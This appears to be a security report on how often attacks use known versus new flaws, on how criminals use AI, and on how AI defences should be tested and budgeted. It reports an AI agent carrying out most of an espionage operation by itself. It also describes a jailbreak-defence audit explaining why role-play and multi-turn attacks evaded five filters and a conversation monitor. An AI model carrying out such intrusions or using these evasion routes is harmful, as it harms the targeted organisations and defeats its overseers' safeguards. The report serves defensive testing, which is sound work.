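Many intruders don't need a software flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that only 32% of the break-ins investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, began with one. Others began with a deceptive phone call, a stolen password or a foothold that another criminal group had already established. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) gives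 a similar share, 31%, for breaches that began with a software flaw.

When attackers do exploit a flaw, it is usually one that is already public. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, added 495 to its list in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) compares the earliest sign of an attack on each one with the date it appeared in CVE, the public list of vulnerabilities:

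| First known attack | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years later | 93 | 19% |
| More than 4 years later | 55 | 11% |

About three quarters of these vulnerabilities were therefore public before anyone is known to have exploited them. Not all of the other 116 were zero-days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) explains that some flaws appear in public advisories first and enter CVE only after attacks have begun. The table also leaves out vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting before 2026, so it understates how much attackers reuse old vulnerabilities. On the other hand, it omits zero-days that nobody has detected.

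Rapid7 (2026), another security company, likewise found that attackers in 2025 favoured dependable methods over new exploits.

Defenders have less time to react than they used to. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Verizon warns that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Kutscher estimates that attacks began, on average, seven days before the software's maker released a fix, though a few flaws exploited long before their fixes could produce that mean even if most attacks came afterwards.

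Zero-days are less common but can do a lot of damage. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. When they could identify the attacker, it was most often a spyware vendor or one of its customers, followed by state espionage groups. Groups seeking money used nine. But a single zero-day can affect many victims. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the three vulnerabilities its investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them. A company that prepared only for published flaws would have been exposed to some of the year's worst attacks.

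Attackers also reuse zero-days once they become public. Mandiant describes a flaw in SAP business software that at least four groups probably exploited before the fix came out in April 2025. Six more groups started using it afterwards. A test for the published attack would have come too late for the earliest victims but could have helped later ones.

These figures apply only loosely to AI systems. Old software flaws stay useful to attackers because many customers are slow to install updates. A company that hosts its own model, however, can fix it for every user at once, as OpenAI seems to have done with the AIM jailbreak. A model that people download and run themselves is more like conventional software, since its developer can't force anyone to update it.

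### What attackers do with AI

Criminals who use AI also seem to rely mostly on familiar methods. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques for attacking computer networks. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted one of its categories. The most common use of AI was writing malware (560 accounts).

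The perfect fit is partly a result of the method. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, then described each user's behaviour in the catalogue's terms. A more useful figure comes from a joint analysis by Verizon and Anthropic, in which less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget.

The most dangerous attacker in Anthropic's study used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. This attacker stood out by having an AI agent carry out most of a spying operation on its own, from finding targets to stealing their data. In this report's terms, the operation was a recombined attack. Testing each technique separately would not have shown how quickly an agent could work through all of them. Guru and colleagues note that ATT&CK has no category for this kind of automation.

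The study covers only people Anthropic caught, and a user with an unfamiliar method may be harder to catch. It also describes how criminals use AI, not how they attack AI systems, so a developer can't use it to predict which jailbreaks or prompt injections to expect. Garrity gives some evidence on attacks against AI products. Of the 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, 28 were in software such as tools for building models and running agents. Attackers who exploited one such tool, LangFlow, stole login details and installed cryptocurrency miners. A company that tests its assistant only for prompt injection could miss a familiar kind of flaw in the software around it.

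This evidence may also be going out of date. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon's annual report as saying that AI has so far been "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". The same report adds that this assessment might already be obsolete. Its data come from 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### An audit that used public prompts

Known attacks can also expose a weak defence with little effort. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six jailbreak defences on six open-weight models. For five of the defences, they used 100 jailbreak prompts, taken mainly from forums, code repositories and research papers, without adapting them to the defences. The prompts were in ordinary language, for example as role-play or a hypothetical scenario.

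All five defences change or inspect the user's prompt, and each relies on an assumption about what an attack looks like. The table gives the average success rate over the six models:

| Defence | How it works | Assumption about the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers | A few wrong characters will break it | 15.2% |
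| Erase-and-Check | Cuts text from the end and runs a filter on each shorter version | It is a separate string at the end of a harmful request | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the words in each of seven copies, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote | Filling the gaps removes it | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt seven times and takes a vote | Rewording removes it but keeps the meaning | 16.0% |
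| Perplexity Filtering | Blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable | It looks unlike normal writing | 11.5% |

These assumptions hold for GCG, which adds a fragile string of odd characters to a request, but not for a story in which a character explains how to make a weapon. There, the attack depends on the story's meaning, which survives a few misspellings or a faithful rewording.

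Pratap and colleagues wrote down what each failure should look like before they examined the results. For instance, if the attack was spread through the whole prompt, cutting more text should not help Erase-and-Check. The success rate was indeed 13.16% whether it cut 10%, 30% or 50% of the text. The perplexity detector never flagged a prompt in 3,000 tests.

The sixth defence monitors a whole conversation and raises an alarm when signs of harm accumulate. It relies on attacks making the conversation look more suspicious as it goes on. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 conversations that split a harmful request over four turns. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of them, and the monitor caught only 12.1% of those successes. It also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the other conversations. The researchers count these as false alarms, but they seem to have been failed attacks rather than harmless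 conversations. The monitor's original developers had reported stopping 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues had to choose the rule for adding up suspicion themselves, and a simple keyword search supplied the scores in half the conversations, so an improved version might perform better.

Some of the smaller differences between defences are probably noise. The attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1 was zero without a defence and 11% with Erase-and-Check, but Erase-and-Check is a filter that can only block prompts, so it shouldn't make a model answer more of them. The study's most striking claim is that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, raising the success rate from 24% to 38%. That result therefore needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. In the one large improvement, Self-Denoised Smoothing halved the success rate against Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28%, but none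 of the defences protected both of the weaker models well.

### Why a failure says more than a success

If known attacks often succeed, the system is certainly weak, but if they rarely do, a better attack may still exist outside the suite. In the audit, Granite 4.1 answered 56 of the 100 prompts with no defence in place, which is enough to show that anyone who can copy text from a forum can misuse it. Four other models refused all 100. When Pratap and colleagues spread the requests over several turns, attacks on those four succeeded between 5% and 75.7% of the time, even with the monitor running, with the highest rate on DeepSeek-R1. Multi-turn attacks were already well known, so the test those models had passed didn't cover every known class of attack.

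Known attacks are therefore worth running first. If a defence fails, its developer can fix it before paying for an adaptive search or a competition. If it passes, it has met a minimum standard like the one FAR.AI's leaderboard sets, though a pass means little if the attacks were developed on much weaker models, since such attacks often don't transfer to stronger ones.

A failure can also show which assumption was wrong. A developer who realises that a filter flags only strange text can see that it will miss every fluent attack, including ones nobody has written yet.

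A defence can fail a test without contradicting its developers' claims. Perplexity Filtering's developers had warned that it fails on prompts written by people. The audit confirms this, which matters most to anyone who installed the filter without reading the warning.

### Keeping old flaws fixed

Software engineers who fix a flaw usually add a test that will fail if the flaw returns, then run it on every later version. This is called regression testing. An AI developer can do the same by keeping each successful attack in its test suite after fixing the weakness it exploited.

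Language models need to be retested against known attacks at least as much as other software does. A fix to an ordinary program usually stays in place until somebody changes that part of the code, but training a model to do one thing better can make it worse at something else. Changes to other parts of the system can also have side effects. Zhang and colleagues found that their preprocessor made CodeAttack more successful.

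A regression suite should report results for each attack separately. Suppose a developer has blocked 500 attacks, but one of them works every time against a new version of the model. The average success rate is only 0.2%, yet an attacker who uses that one attack will succeed every time.

The developer should also run each attack several times, because a model's answers vary. If an old attack starts working again 10% of the time, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing it, while 20 runs have an 88% chance. Running 500 attacks 20 times each takes 10,000 prompts. At one cent per prompt, that is $100, a small expense for catching known flaws that return.

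The exact text of an old attack may be in a new model's training data, so a test suite of known attacks should include rewordings that the developer has kept out of training. It should also include harmless requests that resemble the attacks, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything that looks similar.

OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests whose attacks no longer worked. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to compare models, but a regression test should keep such attacks because its purpose is to check that they still fail. A developer can stop publishing the score and still run the test before every release.

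### Dividing a budget

Once old attacks seldom work, a developer has to decide how much more to spend on them. Suppose a company expects 10,000 known attacks next year, each of which would cost it $100 if it succeeded. It also expects two new attacks that would cost $1 million each. It can afford one of two projects:

- **Better training against known attacks** would cut their success rate from 5% to 0.5%.
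- **Tighter limits on what its assistant can do** would cut the success rate of new attacks from 80% to 40%.

The expected saving is the number of attacks, times the harm each success does, times the fall in the success rate:

Known attacks: 10,000 × $100 × 0.045 = $45,000

New attacks: 2 × $1,000,000 × 0.40 = $800,000

The limits save almost 18 times as much money as the training project. The training project looks better in a test report, though, because it cuts an attack's chance of success to a tenth, while the limits only halve it.

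The answer changes if the company has already limited the possible harm. If a spending cap limits the cost of each attack to $10,000, the second project saves at most 2 × $10,000 × 0.40 = $8,000, and the training is the better choice. The two projects save the same amount when each new attack would cost $56,250.

The number and skill of the attackers matter too. With 200,000 known attacks instead of 10,000, the training would save $900,000 and come out ahead even without the cap. A free chatbot with millions of users may well face that many people copying jailbreaks from forums. An assistant used by diplomats may face far fewer attackers, but some could be espionage groups that use zero-days. If the company stopped defending against known attacks, more would succeed, and their number would probably grow as more people tried them.

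After the training project, old attacks would cost the company only $5,000 a year, so further work on defending against them could save at most that much.

The calculation so far assumes that each new attack happens once. Suppose instead that one becomes public and others copy it 20 times a day, with an 80% success rate and each success causing the maximum $10,000 of harm. The company then loses $160,000 a day. The total would be $320,000 if it fixed the flaw in two days and $4.8 million if it took 30. Noticing and fixing flaws quickly could therefore be worth more than either project.

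Fast repair doesn't help if a single successful attack does irreversible harm. Expected savings are also a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt the company or kill people, because no one can average such a loss over many years.

### Threats that are too vivid

The least reliable number in the example is the estimate of two new attacks a year. Nobody has records of attacks that haven't happened yet, so the company had to guess. If the true rate is one every ten years, the limits would save only $40,000 a year, slightly less than the training would. The guess would have to be about 18 times too high to reverse the decision, but the company can't rule that out without records to check it against.

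People who make such guesses can be misled by a good story. The security expert Bruce Schneier uses the term "movie-plot threats" for dramatic, highly specific scenarios that attract more protection than they deserve. For example, a rival company might bribe a caterer to send a calendar invitation on the morning of a merger, with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant leak the contract. Each detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely. If the plot depends on five independent events, each with a one in four chance, the chance of all five is about one in a thousand.

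A defence built for that plot, such as checking invitations from caterers, fails if the attacker sends an invoice instead. It has the same weakness as a defence built for last year's attack, because both depend on guessing the method. The useful part of the story is its outcome, an outsider obtaining the contract. Restricting who can receive the contract protects a company against many other plots too.

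An exaggerated threat can be hard to tell from one that defenders have averted. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that AI could help attackers by finding large numbers of software vulnerabilities, and gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix their own. Garrity considers the danger overhyped so far. Of 1,061 published vulnerabilities found with AI's help, attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. Of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic reported from its project, Garrity could trace 126 to published vulnerabilities, only one of which attackers had exploited.

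These numbers show that the warning had not come true by mid-2026, but they don't show that it was wrong. Many vulnerabilities go unexploited for months after publication, and the project's purpose was to fix flaws before attackers used them. Garrity also leaves open whether attackers will exploit more vulnerabilities as capable models become more widely available. A company that pays for protection against such a threat can at least write down beforehand what it expects to see and by when, so that it has a reason to stop paying if nothing happens.
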